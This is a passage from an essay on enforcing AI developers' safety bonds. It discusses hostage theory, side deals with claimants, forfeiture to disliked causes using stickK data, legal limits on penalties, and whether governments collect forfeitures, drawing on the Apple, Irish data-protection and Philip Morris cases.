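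A different approach is to make the bargaining harder. *Scotch Poker* (2023), a set of slides about bribes between an inspector and the person she inspects, proposes dealing each of them a private hand so that both bargain with incomplete information. According to the slides, this deters simple bribes but not bribes through an arbitrator, so they add a shared card to confound the arbitrator.

A rough version for the bond would keep the claimant's share secret from the developer. Suppose that the trustee tells only the claimant whether its share is 20% or 100%, with equal odds, and that the developer can make one offer. An offer of $280 million would buy off the claimant in either case. An offer of just over $40 million would buy off only a claimant with a 20% share, and fighting a claimant with a 100% share would cost the developer $320 million. The low offer therefore costs an average of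 $180 million, so the developer makes it. If the share were openly 60%, the developer could settle for $160 million. Hiding the share adds only $20 million to the cost of a breach, but it sends half of the claims to a ruling.

### Hostages that the holder wants to keep

Economists also call a pledge of this kind a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how businesses use hostages to make their promises to each other believable. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives a simple model in which a person who wants to be trusted puts up a hostage and loses it if he abuses the trust. His promise is believable if the hostage is worth more to him than he could gain by cheating. The hostage's value to the person who holds it makes no difference in this model.

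Whether the holder values the bond matters if the holder can cheat too. Raub imagines an employer who pays to train a new employee and fears that he will leave. The employee could bind himself by signing a contract to repay the training costs if he quits early, or by buying a house near the office that he would have to give up if he took a job elsewhere. If the employer can collect the repayment, it has some reason to make his job unpleasant once it no longer needs him, but it gets nothing if he sells his house. Raub takes the term "expropriation hazard" from Williamson's later work for the danger of pledging something the other side would like to have, and notes that the house avoids it.

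One advantage of giving the hostage to the other side is that it compensates them. Raub shows that compensation may be necessary when a deal can go wrong through bad luck as well as cheating. He also reports that in experiments with trust games and prisoner's dilemmas, hostages that compensated the other side had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. The argument is weaker for a safety bond, because a research fund or charity has usually lost nothing from the breach and has not had to decide whether to trust the developer with anything.

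In *Private Ordering*, Weesie and Raub (1996) compare "hostage institutions", the rules for when somebody loses a hostage and what happens to it afterwards. The holder may receive it, or it may be lost to both parties. Raub treats the second case as equivalent to the holder receiving a hostage he has no use for. He also finds that when an honest person might lose the hostage anyway, there is a limit to how valuable a hostage he will put up. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects a beneficiary to provoke breaches would insist on a smaller bond or refuse to post one.

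If both sides might cheat, one remedy Raub mentions is for both to post hostages. A beneficiary could deposit $20 million of its own and lose it if the adjudicator found that it had provoked a breach or sold its silence. Provoking a breach gained the full-share beneficiary $4 million, so a 20% chance of being caught would make the scheme unprofitable. But few charities could afford the deposit, and those that could might decide the bond was not worth the trouble.

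### Would it help to destroy the money?

If the recipient's interest in the money causes the trouble, the contract could require the trustee to destroy the forfeited assets. A trustee could crush AI chips, but giving $500 million to a central bank to cancel would in effect be a gift to the government. Cancelling the developer's own shares would not work either, because the remaining shareholders would each own more of the company and lose nothing overall.

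Destroying a forfeited bond removes the direct reward for provoking a breach, but it also removes the claimant's financial reason to enforce the bond. The claimant is then in the same position as an official whose agency must pass the money to the treasury. This doesn't matter in Raub's model, because the hostage disappears automatically when somebody abuses trust. A safety bond, however, usually needs a person to find the breach and pay the lawyers.

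Some claimants would bring a claim anyway. For example, a campaign group might value exposing an unsafe deployment at $25 million and have no relationship with the developer to protect. A claim would then be worth $5 million to the group after legal costs. It would accept any payment above that to keep quiet, and the developer would still pay up to $320 million. The range of possible side deals is therefore $315 million wide, wider than in any row of the table above. The group might refuse on principle, but then its *G* is much larger than $25 million, and the contract would depend on finding such a claimant.

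A claimant with nothing to gain from exposure has less bargaining power. It can threaten to spend $20 million to have the developer's money destroyed, but the developer can ignore the threat because carrying it out would only cost the claimant money. The threat becomes believable if the claimant deals with many developers and wants a reputation for following through.

Something can be worthless to its holder and still give the holder power, as in Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper, which Raub retells. The kidnapper wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner therefore confesses to some shameful act, or commits one in front of him. Revealing the secret would earn the kidnapper nothing, but the prisoner would pay to prevent it. The prisoner has gained his freedom by making himself open to blackmail, and a developer whose bond will be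 burned on a claimant's word is similarly exposed.

Destroying the bond makes it less profitable to provoke a breach, but the campaign group may still profit from provoking one and blackmailing the developer if it bargains hard enough. If the group spends $10 million to raise the chance of a breach by five percentage points and can then charge the full $320 million for silence, it expects to receive $16 million. If it instead splits the difference with the developer, it gets about $163 million per breach, so it expects to receive only about $8 million and loses money.

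Destroying the bond also raises the problem that Ann and Ben had with throwing their output away. Once the adjudicator has ruled, everyone involved would rather use the $500 million than destroy it. The developer might offer $100 million to a children's hospital if the trustee returns the rest, and the trustee would find it hard to justify refusing. A fine that goes to a named recipient is safer from this kind of bargaining. As Baliga and Sjöström explain, such a fine only moves money from one person to another, so reversing it cannot leave both of them better off. If the contract calls for destruction, the trustee must have no power to agree to anything else.

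Destroying a forfeited bond works well when the trustee can check the developer's promise without help. If the developer must deliver an outside auditor's report by 1 March, the trustee can see whether it has arrived and destroy the bond if it has not. No claimant is needed, so the developer has nobody whose silence it could buy. But somebody has to investigate whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and that person will need a reason to start and a reason not to sell their silence to the developer.

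## Does the threat work better if the money would go to a disliked cause?

Forfeiting a $500 million bond might hurt a developer more if the money were paid to an organisation it opposes than if the money were destroyed. The idea seems to go back to *The Blackmail Diet*, a 1984 book whose author, John Bear, promised to lose 70 pounds in a year or pay $5,000 to the American Nazi Party. Beeminder, a company whose users pay it when they miss their goals, tells the story on its blog. Most of the evidence on whether such threats work comes from stickK, a website where people promise to diet, stop smoking or finish a thesis.

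### How a stickK contract works

*Sticky Goals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how a stickK contract works. A user writes down a goal and a deadline, and may stake between $5 and $9,999 a week on it. In an ongoing contract, she reports every week and loses that week's stake if she has failed. In a one-shot contract, she reports once, at the deadline, and loses either the whole stake or nothing. StickK charges her credit card after a failure.

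She also names a referee, who can be a friend or herself, to approve or reject her reports. She then chooses who gets any money she forfeits: a friend, a charity or an anti-charity. The anti-charities are organisations on either side of issues such as abortion. stickK calls the anti-charity its most popular option, and Lee and colleagues found that 56% of contracts with a stake named one.

The anti-charity does not watch the user, allege a failure or argue with the referee, and it may never learn that the contract exists. StickK's records can therefore help to show how much a disliked recipient deters, but they cannot show whether such a recipient would enforce a safety bond or abuse it.

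### What stickK's records show

Lesser, Thompson and Luft (2018), in *Association between Monetary Deposits and Weight Loss in Online Commitment Contracts*, analysed 3,857 weight-loss contracts from 2013. They compared weekly weight loss between users who staked money and users who didn't, adjusting for several differences between the users and between the contracts. A press release from the Palo Alto Medical Foundation Research Institute (2016), where they did the work, also gives the share of users who reached their final goal. Lee and colleagues looked at 75,828 contracts of all kinds from 2013 to 2018 and estimated how much higher the success rate was with each recipient, on a scale from 0 to 1.

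| Recipient | Extra weight loss per week, against no stake | Reached final weight goal | Higher success rate, ongoing contracts | Higher success rate, one-shot contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-charity | 0.33% | 37.1% | 0.635 | 0.532 |
| Charity | 0.28% | 24.1% | 0.506 | 0.566 |
| Friend | 0.25% | 21.1% | 0.530 | 0.016 |
| No stake | – | 5.1% | – | – |

In the weight-loss data, the largest gap is between staking money and staking none, and the gap between types of recipient is much smaller. For a 200-pound man on a 16-week contract, the difference between an anti-charity and a charity is about 1.6 pounds. According to the press release, each extra $10 a week at stake was associated with losing another 0.1% of body weight per week. At that rate, a user could match the anti-charity's advantage over the charity by staking another $5 a week.

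StickK advertises that an anti-charity increases the chance of success by 630%. The final-goal success rate was 37.1% for users who named an anti-charity and 5.1% for users who staked nothing, an increase of 627%, which is close to the advertised figure. Compared with users who named a charity, the increase is 54%.

Among the one-shot contracts, those that sent forfeited money to a charity did slightly better than those that sent it to an anti-charity. This matters because a bond that forfeits all $500 million after a single breach looks more like a one-shot contract than a weekly one.

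*Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* (Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEps, 2023) found a similar pattern in 17,654 stickK contracts. Users who staked money were 60 percentage points more likely to report success than those who did not. Among those who staked money, users who named an anti-charity were another 6 points more likely to report success than those who named a charity or a friend.

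### Does the anti-charity cause the success?

All these users chose their own contracts. Someone determined to lose weight may agree to forfeit $100 to a lobby she hates because she doesn't expect to pay it, and she might have done just as well with any other recipient. Lesser and Brimhall's team both warn that their data cannot separate the contract's effect from the motivation of the people who chose it.

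In Lee and colleagues' data, the user was also the referee for two thirds of the contracts with money at stake. A user who has missed her target has more reason to lie if the money would go to a group she despises than if it would go to her sister. Lesser and colleagues found that users whose contracts had no verification reported more weight loss than those whose contracts did, and Lesser thought that being watched probably kept people honest. StickK also treats a missing weekly report as a failure, and users with nothing at stake have little reason to keep reporting, so some of the "failures" may be people who lost the weight and forgot about the website.

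A safety bond creates the same temptation to lie, because a more painful forfeiture also gives the developer more reason to hide a breach.

An experiment can avoid self-selection by assigning recipients at random. Brimhall and colleagues came close to doing this in their first study. They gave 252 people $2.50 each and ten rounds of a tedious task, finding a particular letter in a block of text. Each wrong answer moved 25 cents to an organisation. Some participants chose for themselves between the organisation they most supported and the one they most opposed, while others chose for a stranger. Only 4% of those choosing for themselves picked the opposed organisation, compared with 33% of those choosing for a stranger.

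The 4% were five people. They got 6.4 rounds right on average, against 5.5 for the 120 who had named an organisation they liked, and a difference that size could easily be chance. A separate group of 86 people did the same task, but the researchers assigned their recipients at random, which makes this the fairest test of an anti-charity in any of these studies. Brimhall and colleagues report "a similar pattern" in this group and say that the type of contract may have a causal effect, but they call the results preliminary and leave the details to a supplement. If the two halves of the group were about equal and their scores varied as much as in the main study, the comparison could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about two rounds in ten.

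The same article has better evidence on who would agree to such a contract. In a later study of 1,001 people, participants rated anti-charity contracts as more effective than charity contracts but less morally appropriate. This time the choice was hypothetical, and they again chose anti-charities more often for other people (50%) than for themselves (39%). Most of the gap came from a belief that anti-charities work better on other people. AI executives may well think the same, so a regulator might favour an anti-charity that no developer would name voluntarily.

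### How much does it hurt to pay an opponent?

Gershon and Fridman (2022), in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*, measured how much people dislike giving money to an opposing side. They told participants in the United States and Britain about planned donations to organisations on both sides of a dispute, such as gun control or party politics. Some participants then had to choose between adding $1 to the opposing side's donation and taking $1 from their own side's. Only 26% added the dollar. Participants who believed that their own side made better use of money could have limited the damage to their cause by adding the dollar, but an even smaller share of them, 23%, did so.

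In a second study, on abortion, Gershon and Fridman asked 268 people how much they would take from their own side to avoid giving the other side $1. The median answer was $1.50 and the average was $3.85. About 28% gave up their side's entire $10 donation.

Participants were spending the researchers' money, so their answers do not directly give *k*, the loss a developer feels from each forfeited dollar. But suppose somebody would pay 20 cents of her own money to get $1 to her side. If she gave the median answer, she would pay 30 cents to keep $1 from the other side, so each dollar she forfeited to that side would feel like losing $1.30. If she gave the average answer, it would feel like losing $1.77. The side-deal calculations assumed $1.50 for a hated recipient, which is plausible for a committed partisan but may be far too high for a company.

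Gershon and Fridman think people are protecting their identity. Giving to opponents seems to reveal more about who you are than withholding money from your own side. If so, the contract should name an opposing organisation rather than a person. After critics found that most people would help an individual opponent, Fridman and Gershon (2023), in *Reply to Kasper et al*, tested both organisations and individuals. They found that 33% of people would add $1 to an opposing organisation's donation, and 47% would add it to an individual opponent's.

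The aversion also depends on what people think their own side would do. In another of Gershon and Fridman's experiments, 39% of participants chose to help the opponents, compared with 58% when the researchers made helping look like the norm within the participants' own group. An executive may not mind a payment much if colleagues regard it as an honourable way to settle a broken promise.

### Does a company have dislikes?

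A company has no identity to protect, but it can still have a business reason not to want a particular recipient to get the money. If an opposing fund would spend the $500 million lobbying for costly rules, the developer might have to pay to lobby against them. If it spent 50 cents to counter each forfeited dollar, *k* would be 1.5.

Two networks of political funds that fought over US AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections are candidates for such a recipient. Leading the Future favours light federal rules in place of separate state laws. Its donors, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have given it $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First favours stricter oversight and had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

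By its own account, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites lower totals from a CNBC count of federal filings up to 20 October, about $39 million for groups seeking stronger safeguards and $34 million for Leading the Future. Even on the higher figures, a single forfeiture of $500 million would be more than four times the two networks' combined spending.

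The money could also go to a campaign to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, which would threaten every developer's business if it succeeded. A smaller fund, Guardrails Alliance, has said it will oppose candidates the AI industry backs, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Whether any of these recipients would make a forfeiture hurt more depends on whose feelings count, because shareholders, executives and staff may disagree.

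**Shareholders** mostly care how the recipient would affect the value of their shares. Some also have strong political views. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has a large stake in OpenAI and accounts for about $100 million of Leading the Future's money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Other big investors hedge. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the political committees of Amazon and Alphabet, which have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI, give to both parties. For a pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies, *k* is probably close to 1 unless the recipient can get a damaging law passed.

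**Executives** are more promising targets for this threat, because each bears only a small part of the financial loss but can dislike the full amount going to the cause. Suppose an executive owns 1% of the developer and an unsafe deployment would earn the company $1 billion. His share of that is $10 million. If the bond would go to a recipient he neither likes nor dislikes, a 60% chance of forfeiture costs him an expected $3 million, so he favours deployment.

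Now suppose the money would go to a fund he opposes, and he would pay 5 cents of his own money to keep each dollar away from it. Forfeiture then feels like a loss of $30 million, made up of $5 million in money and $25 million from his opposition to the fund. His expected loss rises to $18 million, and he would rather keep the promise. This mild dislike multiplies his loss by six, but it would add only 5% to the company's loss if the company shared it.

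Some executives clearly care that much. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the couple's total political contributions at $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns. But such feelings can change quickly. In September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. During a five-year bond, the executive it was meant to deter might stop disliking the cause or leave his job.

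An executive's politics may differ from his company's. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the political networks, though Anthropic has given money directly to Public First. Naming Public First as OpenAI's anti-charity in a contract would mean assuming that the company shares Brockman's preferences, and OpenAI might reject that choice even if he agreed to it.

**Staff** matter because they may be the only people who know about a breach. They would lose little money if the company forfeited the bond. At the $730 billion valuation of OpenAI that Gallagher cites, an employee with $1 million in shares would lose about $700. It is less clear whether they would mind who received the money. Some people who work on AI worry about it a great deal, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI had become less focused on safety. An engineer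 who shares that worry might think the money well spent on Public First or even a halt campaign.

An engineer who likes the recipient has an extra reason to report a breach, which could help enforcement. But a sympathiser might also skip a safety test without a bribe, which could make a breach cheaper to provoke. The developer could poll its staff before agreeing to a recipient, though the results might embarrass the board.

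For OpenAI, Public First might upset some executives and investors while pleasing some of the staff. Leading the Future is a more natural anti-charity for Anthropic, which has funded the opposing side's campaigns. Each fund also has ties to a competing developer or its investors, which creates further problems.

### Would the disliked cause make a good claimant?

The recipient of a safety bond may have to bring the claim itself, and a hostile cause has some advantages in doing so. It has no grants or model access to lose, so its relationship cost *R* is close to zero. It may also gain a lot from winning besides the money. For example, a campaign to halt AI development that proved a developer had released an unsafe model could use that proof in its fundraising.

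Not every hostile cause could enforce the bond. Public First could pay $20 million for lawyers and experts, but a small campaign would need an outside funder. The claim must also be consistent with the cause's own position. Public First could argue that a developer's broken safety promise was serious without contradicting anything it tells voters. If Leading the Future brought a claim against Anthropic, it would have to argue that an AI company deserved to lose $500 million for not being careful enough, and its donors might object to that precedent. It might therefore decide not to bring the claim, even with good evidence and a full share.

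A cause that does want to claim may do so too often, because it can benefit from the accusation itself. Suppose that accusing the developer brings in $15 million of publicity and donations, whatever the ruling. A $20 million claim is then worth making if the chance of winning is above 1%, instead of 4%. If the cause had to repay the developer's legal costs after losing, the threshold would rise to just under 5%, which would still allow many bad claims.

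A political fund would benefit most from making an accusation in the weeks before an election, when it is too late to get a ruling before the vote. The contract could keep claims confidential until the adjudicator has decided, but it could hardly stop the fund from criticising the developer in public. Confidentiality would also delay warnings about a model that really was dangerous.

Wrongly losing the bond hurts a developer more when the money goes to a cause it hates. If each forfeited dollar feels like $1.50, a 5% chance of wrongly losing a $500 million bond feels like an expected loss of $37.5 million instead of $25 million, not counting any harm to the developer's reputation. The developer might reasonably refuse to post the bond.

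Hostility has a mixed effect on side deals. In the earlier calculation, a full-share claimant and a developer that hates it could agree on any price from $280 million to $470 million. But a campaign that secretly took money from the company it denounces would risk losing its supporters if the deal came out, so it might demand much more or refuse. It might prefer a concession, such as the developer's public support for a bill. A trustee would find that deal hard to spot because no money would change hands. Some people would welcome this outcome because the cause gets its law, but the unsafe model would still be on sale.

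### Is it wrong to threaten to fund a bad cause?

A writer on Beeminder's blog objects that anti-charities actively harm the world. He accepts that the threat works, but argues that penalties that do no damage, such as paying a third party who isn't evil, also motivate people. He thinks a commitment contract should leave the world no worse off, with the payer's loss matched by a benefit to somebody else. He also doubts that having to pay a good charity is much of a threat unless the sum is more than the payer can afford. He admits to a conflict of interest, because Beeminder keeps its users' penalties.

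That arrangement has its own weakness. Reeves, one of Beeminder's founders, points out in *perverse incentives and the paradox of beeminder's sting* that users who think Beeminder has earned the money don't much mind paying it. His solution is to raise the stakes quickly, from $5 and $10 to $30, $90 and $270.

A footnote to the blog post defends anti-charities on the grounds that the same sum hurts more, so people can stake less. This helps a person with $50 in the bank, but it is a weaker argument for a company that can raise billions. If *k* is 1.5, the developer would have to post $750 million with a neutral recipient to match a $500 million bond with a hated one. If it gives up a return of 5% a year on the extra $250 million, the larger bond costs it an additional $12.5 million a year. That seems a modest price for avoiding the risk that half a billion dollars goes to a cause that might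 do real harm. However, the larger sum would give a full-share recipient more reason to provoke a breach.

Pairing opposed causes might also reduce the harm. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a $500 million bond, with OpenAI's forfeited to Public First and Anthropic's to Leading the Future. If both companies broke their promises, the two funds would receive equal amounts and might largely cancel each other out. If only one did, its opponents would keep the whole advantage. The causes would therefore balance on average only if the companies were about equally likely to forfeit. Otherwise, the more trustworthy company's side would come out ahead. Even if the two sides balanced perfectly, the bonds could fund $1 billion of political advertising, most of which would be wasted.

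Splitting a single developer's bond between the two sides would avoid the imbalance, but it would defeat the purpose. A donor to Leading the Future would see half the money go to his own side, so the payment might not bother him much.

Beeminder's objection assumes that the cause is bad. On stickK, a supporter of gun control names a gun-rights group and a gun owner names a gun-control group, so at least one of them is wrong about which group is harmful. A developer may likewise hate a recipient that most of the public approves of. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules. Many of them would presumably not mind if a halt campaign got the money. The best anti-charity for a safety bond would be one that the developer dislikes for selfish reasons and nearly everyone else considers useful, but the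 known political funds are too divisive to qualify.

### Would the law allow it?

A shareholder might ask why the directors risked giving $500 million to an organisation that campaigns against the company. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, generally defer to directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the decision. The directors could argue that the bond wins the trust of customers and regulators, and costs far less than $500 million if the company keeps its word. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic could add that their companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The directors' case would be weaker if a slightly larger bond payable to a harmless recipient would have earned the same trust.

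The duties would do less to restrain the directors afterwards. If an unsafe deployment would earn the company $1 billion and forfeit a $500 million bond, the directors could defend it as good business no matter who received the bond, unless the deployment also broke the law.

A more serious obstacle is that courts in common-law countries refuse to enforce penalties. American courts will usually uphold a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, especially where the loss is hard to prove, but they will not uphold one meant to punish. A political fund loses little or nothing when a developer releases an unsafe model, and the only reason to choose a fund the developer hates is to make the breach more painful. The developer's lawyers could therefore argue that the forfeiture is a penalty.

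English law is more forgiving. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether a clause imposes a burden out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. A group that works to make AI safer could claim such an interest more easily than a fund that wants lighter regulation.

The parties could also avoid calling the payment a remedy for breach. The developer might give the trustee $500 million on day one, with instructions to return it if an auditor approves the safeguards by a certain date and otherwise to pay it to the fund. A court might still treat this as a penalty despite the wording, but the developer would have to sue to recover money it had already handed over. Alternatively, the parties could choose the law of a country such as Germany, which gives businesses more freedom to agree on penalties.

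In *Commitment Bonds*, Abramowicz and Ayres (2012) discuss the related danger that a legislature might issue a bond, break its commitment, and then cancel the bond. A company cannot cancel its bond by passing a law, but it can ask a judge to cancel it. If each forfeited dollar feels like $1.50, the developer would spend up to $7.5 million, instead of $5 million, to reduce the chance of forfeiture by one percentage point.

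## Would a government collect?

A government seems the natural recipient of a forfeited bond, because an unsafe model endangers the public and governments routinely collect fines. The developer would mind the loss about as much as losing the money outright, since few companies like or hate a treasury enough to move *k* far from 1. Whether an official would press the claim is less clear, and depends partly on which part of the government gets the money.

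### Treasury, agency or earmarked fund

Suppose a state's attorney general holds the right to claim the $500 million. A claim still costs $20 million and has a 60% chance of success, so it is worth $280 million to the state as a whole. But the attorney general's office pays the $20 million out of its own budget, whoever receives the award.

| Where the forfeited money goes | What the office expects to gain |
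|---|---|
| The general treasury | −$20 million |
| The office, which keeps it all | $280 million |
| The office, but the legislature then cuts its budget by 80 cents for each dollar | $40 million |
| A research programme that the office runs, with 10% for administration | $10 million |
| A research programme that another department runs | −$20 million |

These figures leave out the official's other gains (*G*) and the relationship cost (*R*). When the money goes to the treasury, *G* is the official's only incentive to claim. Lemos and Minzner, in their article on public enforcers, argue that it can be a strong one. They say officials who must hand over every dollar still seek large awards, because a dollar total is an easy way to show results. If so, a larger bond does give an official more reason to claim, since collecting $500 million would get more press than collecting $5 million. Lemos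 and Minzner support their legal argument with examples but don't estimate the size of the effect.

If the legislature earmarks the money for safety research, researchers who expect grants from it would lobby the attorney general to pursue the claim, and might embarrass one who did nothing. But the legislature can easily offset the earmark by cutting its existing research funding. If it already spends $100 million a year on safety research, it can stop for five years and spend the forfeited $500 million instead. The researchers then gain nothing, and the award has in effect gone to the treasury.

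### Ireland and Apple's €13 billion

In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion from Apple, roughly €2,700 for each person in the country. Ireland went to court to have the order annulled.

The dispute concerned two Apple companies that were incorporated in Ireland but not tax resident there. In 1991 and 2007 the Irish tax authority approved how they calculated their taxable profits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Ireland and Others* (2024), the Commission objected that the method left out profits from intellectual property licences because the companies' head offices were outside Ireland. The Commission considered this an illegal subsidy. It told Ireland to recover the money but did not fine the country.

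Ireland's finance minister, Michael Noonan, announced the same day that he would seek an appeal. He gave reasons of principle in the Irish Government's *Minister Noonan disagrees profoundly with Commission on Apple*, such as defending the tax system and preventing the EU from interfering in a national power. He also wanted to show that Ireland "remains an attractive and stable location of choice" for investment, and pointed out that Apple employed thousands of people in Cork.

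Ireland had to recover the money even while it appealed, though it could hold it in escrow until the courts decided. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission refers Ireland to Court for failure to recover illegal tax benefits* gives the deadline as 3 January 2017. By October 2017 Ireland had recovered nothing, and the Commission took it to court. The Irish government called this "regrettable", according to Citi Business News' *EU takes Ireland to court for not claiming Apple tax windfall* (2017).

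Apple finished paying about €14.3 billion, including interest, into the escrow in September 2018, twenty months after the deadline. The Irish Government said in *Minister Donohoe confirms the recovery of the alleged State Aid from Apple* that Ireland had always meant to comply and needed time to set up one of the largest funds of its kind. The EU's competition commissioner then proposed dropping the court action over the delay, according to ITPro's *Apple hands over €14.3 billion in back taxes to Ireland*.

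The case about the order itself continued until September 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice overturned a 2020 General Court ruling in favour of Ireland and Apple and confirmed the order. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Winding up of the Ireland Apple escrow fund* records the last transfer to the state on 9 May 2025, nearly nine years after the Commission's decision. The state received about €14.2 billion in all and spent about €10.3 million on legal fees, including the cost of recovering the money.

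On financial grounds alone, Ireland should have collected at once. The Commission had already found the violation, and the Irish treasury would receive the full sum while spending less than a thousandth of it on collection. Either the government thought that pleasing Apple and other investors was worth more than €13 billion, or it sincerely believed that Apple owed nothing. The General Court's ruling shows that the second view was defensible. Ireland was also an awkward choice of enforcer because the Commission had accused it of granting an illegal subsidy, and collecting the money willingly would have meant admitting that.

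Claiming an AI bond could expose a government's own mistake. Suppose that a government institute tests a model before release and raises no objection. If the model's safeguards later prove inadequate, a claim would show that the institute missed the problem. The body that approved the safeguards should therefore not decide whether to claim.

Ireland eventually got the money because the Commission could sue it for failing to collect, and because escrow kept the money safe during the litigation, so Ireland could collect it within eight months of the final judgment. A bond is in escrow from the first day, but somebody would still need the power to sue a government that ignored a breach.

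### The data-protection fines that Ireland has not collected

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) enforces European privacy law against many of the largest American technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026 and collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5% of the total.

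Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does seem to collect the fines it legally can, according to *Fines*, its table of each fine and its status. In April 2026 the fines totalled €4.04 billion, and companies and public bodies were appealing against 99.5% of that amount. Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the DPC cannot collect while an appeal is pending. Only two fines that were not under appeal remained unpaid, and together they were worth €127,500. The DPC had collected even small fines, such as €5,000 from a credit union and €1,500 from the organisation MOVE Ireland.

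Technology companies, however, usually appeal. They have paid only two of the thirteen fines against them in the table. Meta paid €17 million and Twitter paid €450,000.

The appeals can last for years. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021. WhatsApp challenged both the fine and an earlier decision by the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, that had settled the regulators' disagreements over the case. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided only that WhatsApp was entitled to challenge the Board's decision, and sent that challenge back to the General Court, in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). Business Recorder reports that a number of other appeals could progress once it is clear how the regulators calculated WhatsApp's penalty. Google added to the pending appeals in November by challenging a €403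 million fine over its use of location data, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

A company profits from the delay if it keeps the money in the meantime. If Meta kept the €1.2 billion for its largest fine for five years, earned 5% a year and owed no interest on the fine, it would make about €330 million. The European Commission limits this advantage for its own competition fines by requiring a company that appeals to make a provisional payment or provide a bank guarantee. With a safety bond, the trustee already holds the money, and the contract can give the interest to the winner.

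Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passes everything it collects to the Irish treasury. It has still fined companies that matter a great deal to Ireland's economy billions of euros, so a regulator with no share of the money will sometimes act. But regulators from other EU countries pushed it to go further. The DPC had proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, and had proposed no fine in the case that cost Meta €1.2 billion. The other regulators may have been stricter because their countries didn't have Meta's European headquarters to lose, but they may also have read the law differently.

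### When states needed Philip Morris to stay solvent

A government that already receives money from a company may side with the company when someone else makes a claim against it. In 1998 four tobacco companies agreed to make annual payments to 46 American states indefinitely. Philip Morris paid a little more than half of the total. In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered the company to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. Philip Morris had to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal.

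Philip Morris said a bond above $1.5 billion would bankrupt it, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. It also warned that it might miss a payment of about $2.5 billion due to the states on 15 April. The attorneys general of 37 states then filed a brief asking Judge Byron to set a bond that would not disrupt payments to the states.

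One of them, Washington Attorney General Christine Gregoire, denied that she was trying "to bail out big tobacco". In a release from her office, she said she was protecting taxpayers who had borne the health costs of smoking. The brief argued that the bond could defeat its own purpose, because a bankrupt Philip Morris could not pay the Illinois smokers either. Both arguments were reasonable, but the states had won that money by suing tobacco companies, and five years later they needed the industry's largest payer to stay in business.

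A state's dependence on the payment did not always decide its position. California had the most to lose, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, yet it did not sign the brief. The attorneys general who did sign also threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment, so they were still pressing their own claim.

Judge Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion, with only $800 million of it in cash, paid in quarterly instalments. A higher court made him restore the $12 billion bond, but the Illinois Supreme Court lowered it again in September (KFF Health News, *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*). The same court threw out the verdict in 2005.

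A single payment from a trustee would not create this kind of dependence. The risk would be greater if the developer paid a forfeiture in instalments or in its own shares, because the government would then need the developer to prosper. A government that relies on the developer's taxes has that problem before anyone posts a bond.

### Agencies that keep what they seize

The obvious way to make an agency less reluctant to collect is to let it keep the money. American police forces have this incentive because federal law and many state laws let them keep a substantial part of the assets they seize in drug arrests. The federal government's own forfeitures rose from $27 million in 1984 to $556 million in 1993.

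In *Finders keepers*, Baicker and Jacobson (2007) examined how police and local governments responded to these laws. They combined records of police seizures with data on local spending, some of it from officials in six states, including California, Florida and New York. They looked at how police budgets changed when seizures rose, and whether police seized more where they could actually keep more.

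Counties took back a significant fraction of the seizures by giving the police less money from other sources. Suppose state law lets a police department keep 80% of a $100,000 seizure, and the county then cuts its budget by $50,000. The department is only $30,000 better off. Baicker and Jacobson found that police respond to this net gain, not just to the percentage in the statute, and that they seized more where they actually kept the assets.

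A safety bond that promised an agency the whole $500 million would face the same problem. The legislature could cut the agency's budget in response, and an agency that expected this would have less reason to claim. In the example above, the claim stops paying for itself once the legislature takes back more than about 93 cents of each dollar. A contract between a developer and an agency cannot stop a legislature from cutting the agency's budget.

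More seizures could mean better policing or more abuse. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky et al., 2019) offers evidence of abuse. Where officials could more easily keep the proceeds, property seizures and some kinds of arrest increased with local deficits, which are no reason to suspect more people of a crime. Drug arrests of white people did not follow this pattern, so the need for money also changed the racial mix of the people arrested.

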